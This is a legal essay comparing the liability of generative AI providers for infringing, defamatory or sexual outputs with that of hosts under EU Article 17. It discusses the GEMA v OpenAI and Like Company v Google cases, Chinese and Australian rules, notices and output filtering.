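The EU has no comparable ban on outputs that copy lyrics or other protected works. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they can show that they meet this requirement by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Measure 2.9 of the code's second draft, from December 2024, committed providers to make best efforts against overfitting, a commitment De Cock wanted to delete. The measure took the "best efforts" standard from Article 17 of the Copyright Directive but applied it to training, which has no equivalent for hosts.

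The drafters gradually softened the duty to prevent infringing output. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, called for reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that would lead a model to produce infringing output repeatedly. Its copyright part applied to all general-purpose models, whereas its transparency part exempted many open-source ones.

In the final text of July 2025, Measure 1.4 commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. The measure applies whether a company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to someone else. Another measure requires a contact point where rightholders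 can complain.

The wording is almost the same as in the Commission's 2016 proposal for hosts, which called for "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The change from overfitting to outputs also gives companies more freedom, because they can remove duplicates from the training data, alter the training or filter the answers, as long as the safeguards are appropriate. But the measure has no list of factors like the one in Article 17(5), so it does not specify how much a company should spend or how many copied passages are too many.

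Unlike Article 17, Measure 1.4 does not depend on rightholders identifying their works. In principle, a signatory must protect every copyrighted text in its training data, even if the owner has never contacted the company. The measure is narrower than Article 17 in that it covers only content the company used to train the model. If a user pastes in the lyrics of a new song and the chatbot repeats them, Measure 1.4 does not apply.

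The code also has much weaker legal consequences than Article 17. Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 regulation says that the Act's codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025. A host that meets the conditions of Article 17 escapes liability to the rightholder, but an AI provider that follows Measure 1.4 gets no such protection. A music rights society could still sue the provider over copied lyrics, and the provider's safeguards alone would not be a defence.

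### Numbers in China, risk in Australia

China has gone further than the EU in quantifying the effort it requires. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the public is responsible for the output as a producer of online content. Forbidden content ranges from obscenity to material that undermines state power. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

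In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that turned these duties into tests, and a national standard succeeded it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 for each test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

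The last figure is unusual because it limits wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. Fixed thresholds also let a company know in advance what it has to achieve, which neither Article 17 nor the EU ban does. But an average over many kinds of content is a poor measure of performance on any one of them. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, a rate that nobody would tolerate for child sexual abuse material. The thresholds are also the same for a start-up and a large company. The Chinese rules are a poor model for deciding what to prohibit because their political categories are so broad.

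Australia scales its duties by risk. Its industry standard for designated internet services has been in force since December 2024. One category, high-impact generative AI, covers services that people can use to generate some of the most heavily restricted material under the national classification scheme. Providers in this category must assess the risk, take measures against outputs such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and keep reviewing and testing their models. The measures must be appropriate, which depends partly on whether they are proportionate to the risk to users in Australia. Companies that breach the standard face civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

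Under this approach, a small image app popular with schoolchildren may have heavier duties than a much larger company whose system only drafts business letters. This seems to fit the purpose of a safety rule better than counting employees or outputs, but it gives companies less certainty than the Chinese figures do.

### The EU ban beside the host standard

A host that makes an unlicensed work available is liable unless it proves that it made sufficient efforts. A provider of a general image generator, by contrast, may supply it unless the system produces prohibited material in a foreseeable and reproducible way and the safeguards are inadequate. Recital 14 cites this limit in justifying the ban as a proportionate restriction of free expression and the freedom to run a business. Proportionality has therefore shaped the ban, but Article 5 does not list it as a factor that a provider can invoke,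 so it has to be considered mainly through the interpretation of the word "reasonable".

| | Host standard (Article 17) | EU ban (Article 5 of the AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Users' uploads make unlicensed works public; the preventive duty requires information from rightholders | A provider supplies a system intended for the prohibited material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks adequate safeguards |
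| Effort | Best efforts to obtain a licence and keep identified works unavailable; removal and stay-down after notice | Reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct misuse; no such defence for a system intended for it |
| Factors | Type, audience and size of the service; type of works; availability and cost of suitable means | The specific system; the state of the art; demonstrable results; foreseeable misuse; for corrections, how the provider released the system |
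| Proof | The host must demonstrate its efforts | No express burden on the provider, but its measures must work "demonstrably" |
| Consequence | Liability to the rightholder; injunctions remain possible even for a diligent host | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with a lower cap for small and medium-sized firms; possible withdrawal or recall of the system |

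## Whether a provider answers for an output as a host answers for an upload

The main argument for applying the host standard to generative AI is that a provider has more control over what its service delivers than a host does. A host under Article 17 must make best efforts to keep specific works off its service, even though its users choose and upload every file. A generative AI provider chooses or builds the model and decides how to filter the results. If responsibility grows with control, the provider should owe at least as much effort as the host.

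### The argument from greater control

The duty to answer for uploads applies to fewer hosts than it first appears. Article 17 excludes personal cloud storage, however many files it holds, so the duty comes from publishing uploads for profit, not from storing them. A chatbot's answer to one person looks more like a file in private storage than like a popular video. But if the chatbot gives the same lyrics to everyone who asks, that becomes hard to distinguish from publication. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that outputs offered through public interfaces may count as communication to the public.

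A provider has more control than a host in some ways and less in others. A host has little influence over what users upload, but it can play, keep or delete each file. A provider can make thousands of outputs more or less likely, but it cannot delete a particular song from the model. This limit would be a serious objection to a duty to guarantee that no prohibited output ever appears. It matters less for a best efforts duty, which requires only the steps a company is able to take.

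Control over a tool also does not obviously create responsibility for what people do with it. The maker of a photocopier designs the whole machine but does not answer for the books people copy on it. However, a photocopier adds nothing to the page being copied, whereas a chatbot that recites a song when given only its title supplies the lyrics itself. If the user pastes in the lyrics and asks for them back in capital letters, the chatbot is much closer to a photocopier. An app that undresses a person in a photograph falls between these cases, because the user supplies the face and the model supplies the naked body, which is the harmful part.

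The argument from control is therefore strongest where the model contributes what makes the output unlawful. Even then, it supports a conclusion only about how much effort the provider owes, not about whether the provider should use the same methods as a host.

### Why the hosting exemption exists

The Digital Services Act's liability exemption for hosts covers only material that a user provided and asked the host to store, because the host did not create it and cannot read everything that arrives. A host liable from the moment of upload would have to vet every file in advance or turn many users away. Recital 18 limits the exemption to companies that remain neutral. It excludes companies whose active role gives them knowledge of the material or control over it, as well as information that the company itself provides.

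A prompt fits the definition easily, as does a photograph that a user uploads for editing. The model's answer fits less well, because the user requested it but did not provide it.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between Search and Platform*, argue that ChatGPT is nevertheless a hosting service because it stores what users type and their custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users configure for a particular purpose. They would classify it as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and they compare its systemic risks with those of the very large services that the Act regulates most strictly.

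Their classification may be right without settling who is liable for an answer. A company can host some of the information on its service and be the source of the rest. If a user writes a defamatory text into a custom GPT, the exemption could protect OpenAI until it learned of the text. The exemption would not necessarily cover a defamatory sentence that the model composes. A translation of a user's text is a harder case because the model puts the user's ideas into new words.

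German courts have mostly treated generated text as the provider's own. London Freelance's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output* describes a case in which an AI Overview, a generated summary that Google shows with its search results, falsely accused a company of dubious business practices. In May 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted a temporary injunction, finding that Google could not present itself as a mere conduit for other people's statements because it "has adopted these claims as its own". Oxford Law Blogs (2026) places this ruling beside decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, which reached similar results through competition law and personality rights. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may take a different view.

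A provider outside the hosting exemption is in some ways worse off than a large video site. The video site also loses the general exemption for copyright, but Article 17 gives it a substitute if it makes best efforts, while a company whose model produces the copy has no such substitute.

### The user's prompt and GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two companies in the OpenAI group in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songwriters. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions.

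OpenAI replied that its models had learned statistical patterns and did not store copies of particular texts. It argued that the user is responsible for any infringement, because an output appears only after somebody enters a prompt. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI also relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and claimed that rightholders had implicitly consented by putting their works online.

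The Munich Regional Court largely sided with GEMA against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. It held that the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers were both reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). It also held that the text and data mining exception covered preparing the training material but not the training itself.

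The judges held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. They reasoned that the prompts were simple, and that OpenAI operated the models, for which the lyrics had been selected as training data. OpenAI was also responsible for the models' architecture and for the memorisation. The judges therefore found that the models significantly influenced the outputs and generated their specific content.

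The simplicity of the prompts matters a good deal. A user who asks for the lyrics of a hit song contributes little more than its title. It would be harder to say that the prompt merely triggered the output if the user had typed in half the lyrics and extracted the rest through a long series of disguised requests. The court did not need to decide such a case.

OpenAI's defence that the user's act was decisive would excuse hosts even more readily than AI providers. A person who uploads a song to a video site chooses the exact recording and supplies all of it, yet Article 17 still makes the host answer for the upload. The user may well be liable too, but the work a user had to do to get round the safeguards is mainly relevant to what the provider could reasonably have prevented.

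The court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, but dismissed a claim that altered lyrics attributed to the songwriters had violated their personality rights. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, OpenAI must not reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. Conventus Law reports that the judges accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Conventus Law suggests combining output filters with licences or retraining.

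This is stricter than the host standard because OpenAI cannot gain an exemption through its efforts to prevent infringement. Those efforts could affect damages, which under German copyright law depend on intent or negligence, but they are not a defense to an injunction.

The ruling was not final as of September 2026, because an appeal was pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the first court saw no need to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. When it ruled, the Court of Justice already had its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian court had referred in April 2025.

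### Precautions in Like Company v Google

Like Company runs a free, ad-funded news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, writes that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article mentioned neither the pool nor the critics.

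Like Company relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control how internet companies use their publications online, rather than on copyright in its articles. The technology also differs from that in GEMA's case. Gemini can retrieve current web pages when a user asks a question and use them to compose its answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. It can therefore copy an article that its model never memorised.

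On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's advocates general, gave his opinion. Advocates general are independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges decide. The press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), summarises his tests. The publisher's right protects the way an article tells its story and leaves the facts free. Whether the chatbot reproduces the article in the legal sense depends on two things:

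- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall;
- whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original.

As a rule, Szpunar would find that an article has been made available to the public where its expression is systematically recognisable, to that same extent, in answers to questions on the subject. One unlucky answer is not enough. His test partly answers the objection that a chatbot's answer reaches only one person at a time, because an answer that many people can get by asking begins to work like a publication.

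He would hold the provider responsible for these uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes these measures as those one can expect of a careful operator and notes that the opinion does not specify them. Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing the answer with the original.

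Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, has already proposed applying a host standard to a generative AI provider. His wording closely follows the Court's own test for hosts. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), decided under the law that preceded Article 17, the Court asked whether a platform had taken the technological measures that a reasonably diligent operator would take to counter infringement credibly and effectively.

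Under Article 17, the host performs the act of communication by definition and must then qualify for an exemption, whereas under Szpunar's approach, the provider's precautions help determine whether it is responsible in the first place. A careful company could escape liability under either approach. But either of Szpunar's two grounds is enough on its own, so good filters would probably not protect a service from liability if its business consists of retelling other people's articles.

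Like Company may gain little from this. Rijo reports that the company's example does not appear to meet the test for infringement, which is unsurprising because much of the summary was invented. But invention is a poor defence in general, because a made-up answer about a person or company can lead to a claim like the one Google faced in Munich. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles for chatbots by making them freely accessible.

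The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as under deliberation since 3 November. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious with the case because it could produce a test for whether AI outputs infringe copyright.

If the judges adopt the test, OpenAI could argue that its precautions should count in the GEMA case as well. The argument would have some basis, because the publishers' right takes the concepts of reproduction and making available from general copyright law. GEMA could answer that OpenAI trained its models on the lyrics, whereas Google's chatbot only retrieved an article. The opinion offers much less support for a duty concerning sexual images. Szpunar (2026) observes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that intellectual property law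 can deal with only a small part of what AI will bring about.

### Items the provider has never held

A host can inspect a video before anyone watches it because the file already exists. A provider may object that it has no prohibited output to inspect until a user requests one.

The Munich court rejected the factual basis of this objection for memorised lyrics, finding that the models contained the songs in reproducible form. A provider may not know which texts its model has memorised, but it can test for them. When a judge asked about the risk of memorisation at the hearing in *Like Company*, Google's lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles in this case, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

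The objection is weaker still when the chatbot retrieves its sources. Gemini fetches an article before it writes the answer, so Google can compare the two texts. Google already has the reference file, which a host under Article 17 often has to wait for the rightholder to send.

When a model generates a sexual image of a real person, the provider is right that it did not hold the image beforehand. But if it runs the model on its own servers, it has the finished image before the user does and can check it then. It cannot know in advance exactly which image to expect, so a duty to prevent it has to describe the kind of image or the person shown. Checking against a description makes mistakes more likely, but the provider can still do it.

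### When several firms share the work

The reasoning in GEMA's case was easier because OpenAI had both trained the models and run the chatbot. A language school might instead license a model from a developer and build a chatbot for its pupils that recites protected songs. The school would have had no say in the training data and the developer would never see the conversations, so each could plausibly blame the other.

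EU law has no general rule for dividing responsibility for a harmful output. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive and how difficult it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI product.

One solution is to judge each company by the means available to it. The developer can remove duplicate lyrics from the training data and test the model before release. The school can filter answers and choose a model with a good record. This fits the host standard well, since liability under Article 17 also depends on what the particular service could have done. But if both did what they could and the chatbot still recited the song, the songwriter might have a claim against neither.

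The law could instead make the company that deals with the user liable for the output and let it recover its losses from the developer. This is simpler for the songwriter, because the school is easier to identify than its suppliers, but harder on the school, which may have signed a standard contract that excludes the developer's liability. Legislators could reduce this burden by preventing developers from excluding liability for faults that only developers can correct.

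The Munich ruling makes it harder to divide responsibility cleanly between the company that trains a model and the company that runs it. If a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it, a company that runs the model on its own German server may be storing that copy, even if somebody else trained the model. If the model is open-weight, the company running it may also be the only one able to act, because the developer cannot correct copies already downloaded.

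### What meeting the standard should earn

Article 17 exempts a diligent host from liability. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate certain sexual material allows a company to supply a general image generator that could foreseeably produce such material only if it has adequate safeguards. The two rules therefore give companies different reasons to spend money, even if both require the same filter.

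Suppose a provider can choose among three filters, and the middle one is legally sufficient. The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros a year.

| | Weak filter | Sufficient filter | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the filter | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Expected damages if victims can sue | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total with full liability | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Total if a sufficient filter earns exemption | 7 | 4 | 5 |
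| Total under a condition of sale, if victims also sue | 7 + expected fine | 6 | 5.5 |
| Total under a condition of sale, if nobody sues | 1 + expected fine | 4 | 5 |

With full liability, the provider buys the best filter, because the extra million saves it €1.5 million in damages. An exemption makes the sufficient filter the cheapest choice, so the provider has no financial reason to buy a better one. Under a condition of sale, it has such a reason only if victims can and do sue. If nobody sues, the weak filter is the cheapest choice unless the expected fine exceeds €3 million. With a fine of €35 million, that requires a chance of paying it above about 9% a year. The required chance would be lower if the provider also risked having to withdraw the product.

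Real companies cannot predict damages this neatly, which is the best reason for an exemption. A small provider that might face a ruinous claim whatever it does may abandon a useful product, or may see no point in extra safeguards because it could not pay a large judgment anyway. An exemption gives it a level of effort to aim for, but that level can become a ceiling unless it rises as technology improves.

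An exemption also motivates a company only if somebody would otherwise sue. GEMA is a credible threat because it has lawyers and a catalogue of songs. A woman whose colleague has made a nude picture of her may never learn that it exists, or may not know which app he used. She is unlikely to sue, so the exemption gives the app's provider little incentive. A condition of sale can work even if she never sues, because an authority can test the app, but the authority may hesitate to withdraw a popular image generator that most people use lawfully.

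The two arrangements also differ in who bears the remaining loss. If a diligent provider is exempt, the person harmed bears the loss when the filter fails. An exemption seems defensible for song lyrics, where the loss may be little more than a missed licence fee. But the harm from a sexual image can be severe, and good safeguards should not deprive the victim of compensation. The EU ban is consistent with this, since Article 5 of the AI Act allows the provider to supply the system but gives it no immunity from a civil claim.

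Even for lyrics, an AI exemption should keep the condition that a company first make best efforts to obtain a licence. A video site that blocks a song loses any audience the song would have brought, but an AI provider that blocks the lyrics in its answers may still benefit from having trained its model on them. If good filtering alone were enough for the exemption, the provider would have little reason to pay the songwriter.

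## What makes a prohibited output specific

Under Article 17's standard for hosts, a work is specific if its rightholder has named it and supplied the data needed to find it. This standard suits a songwriter who objects to a chatbot's answers much better than a woman who fears that a colleague will generate nude pictures of her. The songwriter can tell the provider exactly which words to block, but the woman cannot identify pictures that do not exist yet.

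In *The Liability system of Art. 17 DSMD and national implementation*, Spindler compares this information to an early notice, because it arrives before anyone has uploaded anything, whereas an ordinary notice concerns a file already on the service. He adds that the host does not have to check whether the information is correct, so just claiming to own a song could be enough to trigger the duty. "Specific" therefore describes how well somebody has identified the target, regardless of how strong their legal claim is.

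### The ban on general monitoring

Hosts work from lists largely because Article 15 of the E-commerce Directive of 2000 bars states from imposing a general obligation on them "to monitor the information which they transmit or store", or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. The Digital Services Act now contains this rule.

About 40 academics gave two reasons for the ban in a 2016 open letter, which *An academic perspective on the copyright reform*, by Stalla-Bourdillon, Rosati and colleagues, reproduces. The ban keeps expensive screening technology from becoming a barrier to new companies, and it stops private companies from inspecting everything their users store or send. The EU's Court of Justice relied on the second reason in 2011 and 2012, when it rejected the filters that the Belgian royalty society Sabam sought at the internet provider Scarlet and the social network Netlog.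 The Court tied the ban to the rights to data protection and freedom of expression.

Lawyers disagree about what makes monitoring general. The signatories argued that a filter comparing all uploads with a list is general monitoring because it watches every user. Spindler replies that the preventive duty in Article 17 covers only works about which rightholders have supplied information, so it is not a duty to check everything. He does find such a duty in the separate obligation to seek licences, since a host cannot seek a licence for a work it does not know it has. Both descriptions of the filter are accurate, since a host with a single song on its list must still check every upload for it. The law has mostly come to accept such filters because they search for specific material.

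### How far "equivalent" content reaches

Users can easily evade an order that covers only exact copies, so courts have had to decide how much variation an order can cover and still be specific. The leading case began when a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens and added a comment insulting Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the party in parliament. The Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Facebook could also be ordered to remove identical and equivalent comments.

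A court can order a host to remove content that is identical or equivalent to content already found illegal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law does not preclude a host provider such as Facebook* (2019). Identical content is covered no matter who posted it. Equivalent content must convey an essentially unchanged message and contain the elements specified in the court order. RPC's *Obligations to remove content* gives the person's name as an example of such an element. Any difference in wording must also be small enough that the host does not have to make an "independent assessment". Recent ECL (2019) notes that automated tools must be able to carry out the search.

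Suppose a court has banned the claim that a councillor called Maria Huber stole money from her party. "Huber pocketed party funds" makes the same claim about the same person, so Facebook would have to remove it. "Has anyone asked how Huber paid for her holiday?" may insinuate the theft, but the order cannot cover that post because somebody has to decide whether it does.

Critics doubted that software could draw this line. Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reports their argument that only a human can interpret the message a post conveys, and the Court had located the illegality in the message rather than in particular words. The objection has weakened since, because language models recognise paraphrases far better than a keyword search does. But recognising that two sentences mean the same thing does not settle whether either is unlawful, which a court had already decided in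 the Austrian case. The limit makes most sense if it depends on whether the host has to make a new legal judgement, whether through a person or software. The Court applied the same limit to copyright filters when it rejected Poland's challenge to Article 17.

German courts have considered how much human judgement they can require of a host. A false quotation circulated on Facebook with a picture of the Green politician Renate Künast. Meta removed the post after she reported it but refused to prevent similar ones, Loschelder (2026) writes. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held that it can be reasonable to expect a host to have people compare versions with a different layout case by case, because these might still attribute the quotation to her, according to the law firm Heuking (2024). Digital Watch's *German court orders Meta to delete defamatory content* describes this manual check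 as an addition to automated matching. It is still undecided whether requiring the check goes too far. The EU's Court of Justice is now to rule on questions from the case, Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*.

The Frankfurt court also ruled on deepfakes of Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter. According to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, Meta had no duty to look for the videos before the first notice, but after that it should have blocked a second, almost identical video without waiting for another complaint. Because the ruling concerns near-copies, it gives only limited help against a generator that can put the same man in a new scene every time.

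### Known items, known subjects and open categories

The three prohibited outputs that matter most here differ in how much anyone can tell the provider in advance.

A song's lyrics are a known item. The songwriter, the publisher or a royalty society can supply the full text, and the provider can compare its answers with it. The provider still has to decide how long a match must be to count. Lee and colleagues describe an optional filter in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot that checks suggestions and their surrounding code against public code in stretches of about 150 characters. A match of 149 characters would pass, although it could still raise a copyright problem. The provider may also have to find out whether it has a licence and whether an exception such as quotation applies, which it cannot determine from the lyrics alone.

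A provider trying to prevent intimate images of a named person knows whom they would show, but not what they would look like. The person can supply her name, photographs of her face and a statement that she does not consent. The provider can use these to try to recognise her in new pictures. It must then judge whether each picture is sexual, whether it shows her and whether she agreed to it. This is much more than the Austrian court order required of Facebook, because only her name or face stays the same from one picture to the next.

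Registration is also an unattractive way to protect people, because a woman would have to anticipate the abuse, find every provider that might produce it and give each one data about her face. The provider often does not need that data. When a user uploads a colleague's portrait and asks the app to undress her, the user has supplied the reference picture. The provider does not need to know her name to refuse to make sexual images from photographs of real people unless they have given verified consent. This rule protects people who have sent no notice, but it also means refusing some requests from adults who want such images of themselves.

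New child sexual abuse material is an open category. Child protection organisations can supply fingerprints of files they already know, but these do not identify a new image made by a model. Legislators can supply only a definition, which the provider has to apply to each image by judging whether the person appears to be a child and whether the content is sexual. A duty that began only after somebody had identified a particular image could not prevent that image from being made.

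The least specific of these duties is easier to apply than others in some respects. A provider may find it difficult to estimate the age of a generated teenager, but it needs no information from the person shown because consent is irrelevant. The case for requiring a list is also weaker here. Even the academics who opposed copyright filters warned against too readily treating infringement like serious crimes such as child pornography.

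### A notice against future outputs

Lee and colleagues describe a notice to a host as a roadmap because it identifies a file that the host can compare with the original and take down. A notice to a generative service has to cover outputs that do not exist yet and that may resemble the protected work in different ways.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. Suppose an image generator produces a picture of her and Disney sends a notice. Blocking that exact picture would achieve almost nothing because the next one will be slightly different. The service could block the prompt, but users would soon find another. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the notice covers more than the reported prompt or output. In their view, under US law on indirect infringement, it gives the service specific knowledge and obliges it to prevent similar pictures.

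The wider duty also risks blocking pictures of other characters. To stop the model drawing Elsa, the developer may have to steer it away from cartoon characters with blonde hair and blue dresses. The model could then stop drawing Alice in Wonderland and Cinderella too. A filter on finished pictures may avoid this, since it can compare each picture with images of Elsa without changing the model. The notice should therefore identify the protected character, and the provider should choose the means and be responsible for the effect on other pictures.

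Lee and colleagues expect notices in such a system to name works rather than individual outputs, because outputs would be hard to track. Some rightholders might hand over large catalogues, as they do for YouTube's Content ID. That would bring AI providers' duties for songs, films and cartoon characters close to those in Article 17. It would help private individuals much less, because they have no catalogue of the pictures they want to prevent.

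### Blocking false statements after notice

Text about real people allows a narrower kind of notice. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed one in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an article about chatbots that invent crimes or quotations and attribute them to real people. Under his proposal, a company that has been told about a particular false statement by the victim should take reasonable steps to block it, and may be liable for defamation if it does not. Notice matters because, in US law, a public figure generally has to show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A company may not know at first that its chatbot has invented a bribery conviction, but it can hardly claim ignorance after the person has sent proof that there was no trial.

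Such a notice is more specific than a request to prevent all intimate images of someone, because it names both a person and a claim. The chatbot may repeat the claim in different words, but the company can follow the approach in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* and look for the same message about the same person. Its language models are good at this comparison, and a duty to take reasonable steps does not require it to catch every version.

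A more serious objection is that a politician could report a real scandal as an invention, and the company would be tempted to comply because it risks liability only if it ignores the notice. The company could ask for evidence, and some inventions are easy to expose, such as a quotation from a newspaper article that does not exist. If the facts are in dispute, the company could wait for a court to rule, as Facebook could in Austria, but the chatbot may then repeat the allegation against the victim for years. Notice also comes too late for the first person harmed by a statement. Volokh also considered liability for careless design, which would not depend on a notice.

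The Munich injunction against Google gives some idea of how notices work in practice. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), AI-generated summaries in January linked a publishing house to fraud and subscription traps after mixing in information about other firms. The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. The lawyers used the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publisher said that a search on 10 February had still produced a text similar in essential points.

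Google argued that the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publisher had ties to the other firms. It also argued that the request for an injunction was too vague without the exact search terms. The court rejected the second argument, because the summaries in evidence showed clearly enough which statements the publisher wanted stopped. It banned eight allegations about the publisher, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

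The order is close to the kind of block Volokh has in mind, because it lists claims about a named company and does not depend on a particular query. But it came nearly four months after the first letter, and the publisher had lawyers.

### Parodies, lookalikes, shared names and withdrawn consent

A parody can lawfully reuse lyrics from a listed song, and the songwriter cannot identify every lawful use in advance. A notice that covers only the original text will let through a parody with mostly new words. If the notice covers anything recognisably based on the song, it will catch many parodies, and the provider will have to judge whether each one is lawful. The Court of Justice did not want hosts to make that independent assessment, so a notice about lyrics should cover only the original text and close variants of it.

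A ban based on resemblance is harder to keep narrow. American courts have interpreted a person's identity broadly in cases about commercial use. Lee and colleagues cite successful claims by the singer Bette Midler over an advertisement with a sound-alike and by the game-show host Vanna White over one with a robot. A ban on intimate images should not extend this far, because almost any realistic face will resemble somebody. The provider can look for a link to the real person, such as her name in the prompt or an uploaded photograph of her. A request for "a woman who looks exactly like" a named actress contains such a link. If a generic prompt happens to produce a real person's face, the provider has no practical way to know whose it is until she complains.

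A face filter may also block sexual images of a real adult performer who consented to them but resembles the actress. Despite the performer's consent, viewers may mistake her for the actress. A provider could reasonably allow the images if it has verified the performer's identity and nothing presents them as images of the actress.

A name is a poor identifier when many people share it. If a Thomas Müller reports that a chatbot falsely calls him a convicted fraudster, a block on his name would suppress answers about every other Thomas Müller, including one who really was convicted. The notice should state the false claim and add facts that distinguish him, such as his town and profession. Google's later summaries about the publisher included a milder remedy, an express warning not to confuse it with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. These approaches work for text. For images, a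 face identifies a person better than a name does, but registering it reduces that person's privacy.

Consent can also change after a provider has recorded it. A woman who works as a model might allow an app to make sexual images of her and withdraw her permission a year later. A record of consent therefore has to be kept current, unlike a song's reference file, which stays the same for decades. A withdrawal also needs the same identity check as the original permission. Withdrawal should stop new images at once, but it cannot recall images that users have already saved, and under EU data protection law it does not make earlier images unlawful retroactively. If the developer fine-tuned a version of its system on her photographs, blocking her name may not be enough, and the developer may have to retire that version. A provider could not avoid these duties by calling itself a host. Loschelder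 points out that, after the Court of Justice's decision in *Russmedia*, the hosting exemption does not cover obligations under data protection law.

### Checking one's own outputs

A provider that filters its outputs normally checks all of them, since it cannot know beforehand which will be unlawful. It is unclear whether the ban on general monitoring applies to these checks.

On one view, the ban on general monitoring obligations does not apply to a generative AI provider's own outputs. The ban concerns information that intermediaries transmit or store for other people, and the Munich court treated Google's summaries as the company's own content. On this view, a provider that inspects a picture before delivery is checking its own product, much as a newspaper reads its articles before printing them. If this is right, a legislator may require checks for an open category such as child sexual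 abuse material without giving the provider a list of specific images.

The opposite view emphasises users' rights. An answer usually reveals what somebody asked, so a company that checks every answer learns about users' illnesses, affairs and political opinions. By the reasoning of Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, such a check is general because it covers everybody, however narrow its target. The rights to data protection and free expression still apply when a model composes the reply. The prompts and photographs that users supply are in any case their own information, and a provider that stores them may be a host for that part of its service.

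The first view fits the wording of the ban better, at least for the finished output. The danger behind the second view is real, but much of it depends on what happens after the check. Software that blocks a picture and immediately discards the result intrudes far less than a system that stores the conversation, shows it to an employee or reports the user to the police. A law on output filtering could require the first kind of check for every output and allow the others only for a specific reason.

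## How matching an upload differs from checking an output

Hosts and generative AI providers can both check everything that passes through their services. Upload matching measures how similar a new file is to a previously identified one. Output filtering can sometimes do the same, but to catch most prohibited pictures it has to determine what a new picture shows.

### Turning a picture into 256 bits

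A photographer who sells a picture of a harbour may want to keep copies off an image-sharing site. The site could look for identical files with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, and sites change many pixels whenever they compress or resize a picture.

A perceptual hash can still match a picture that has been slightly changed, because similar pictures get similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simplified version. Software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of 25 squares. Each square becomes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average, and the 25 digits form the hash.

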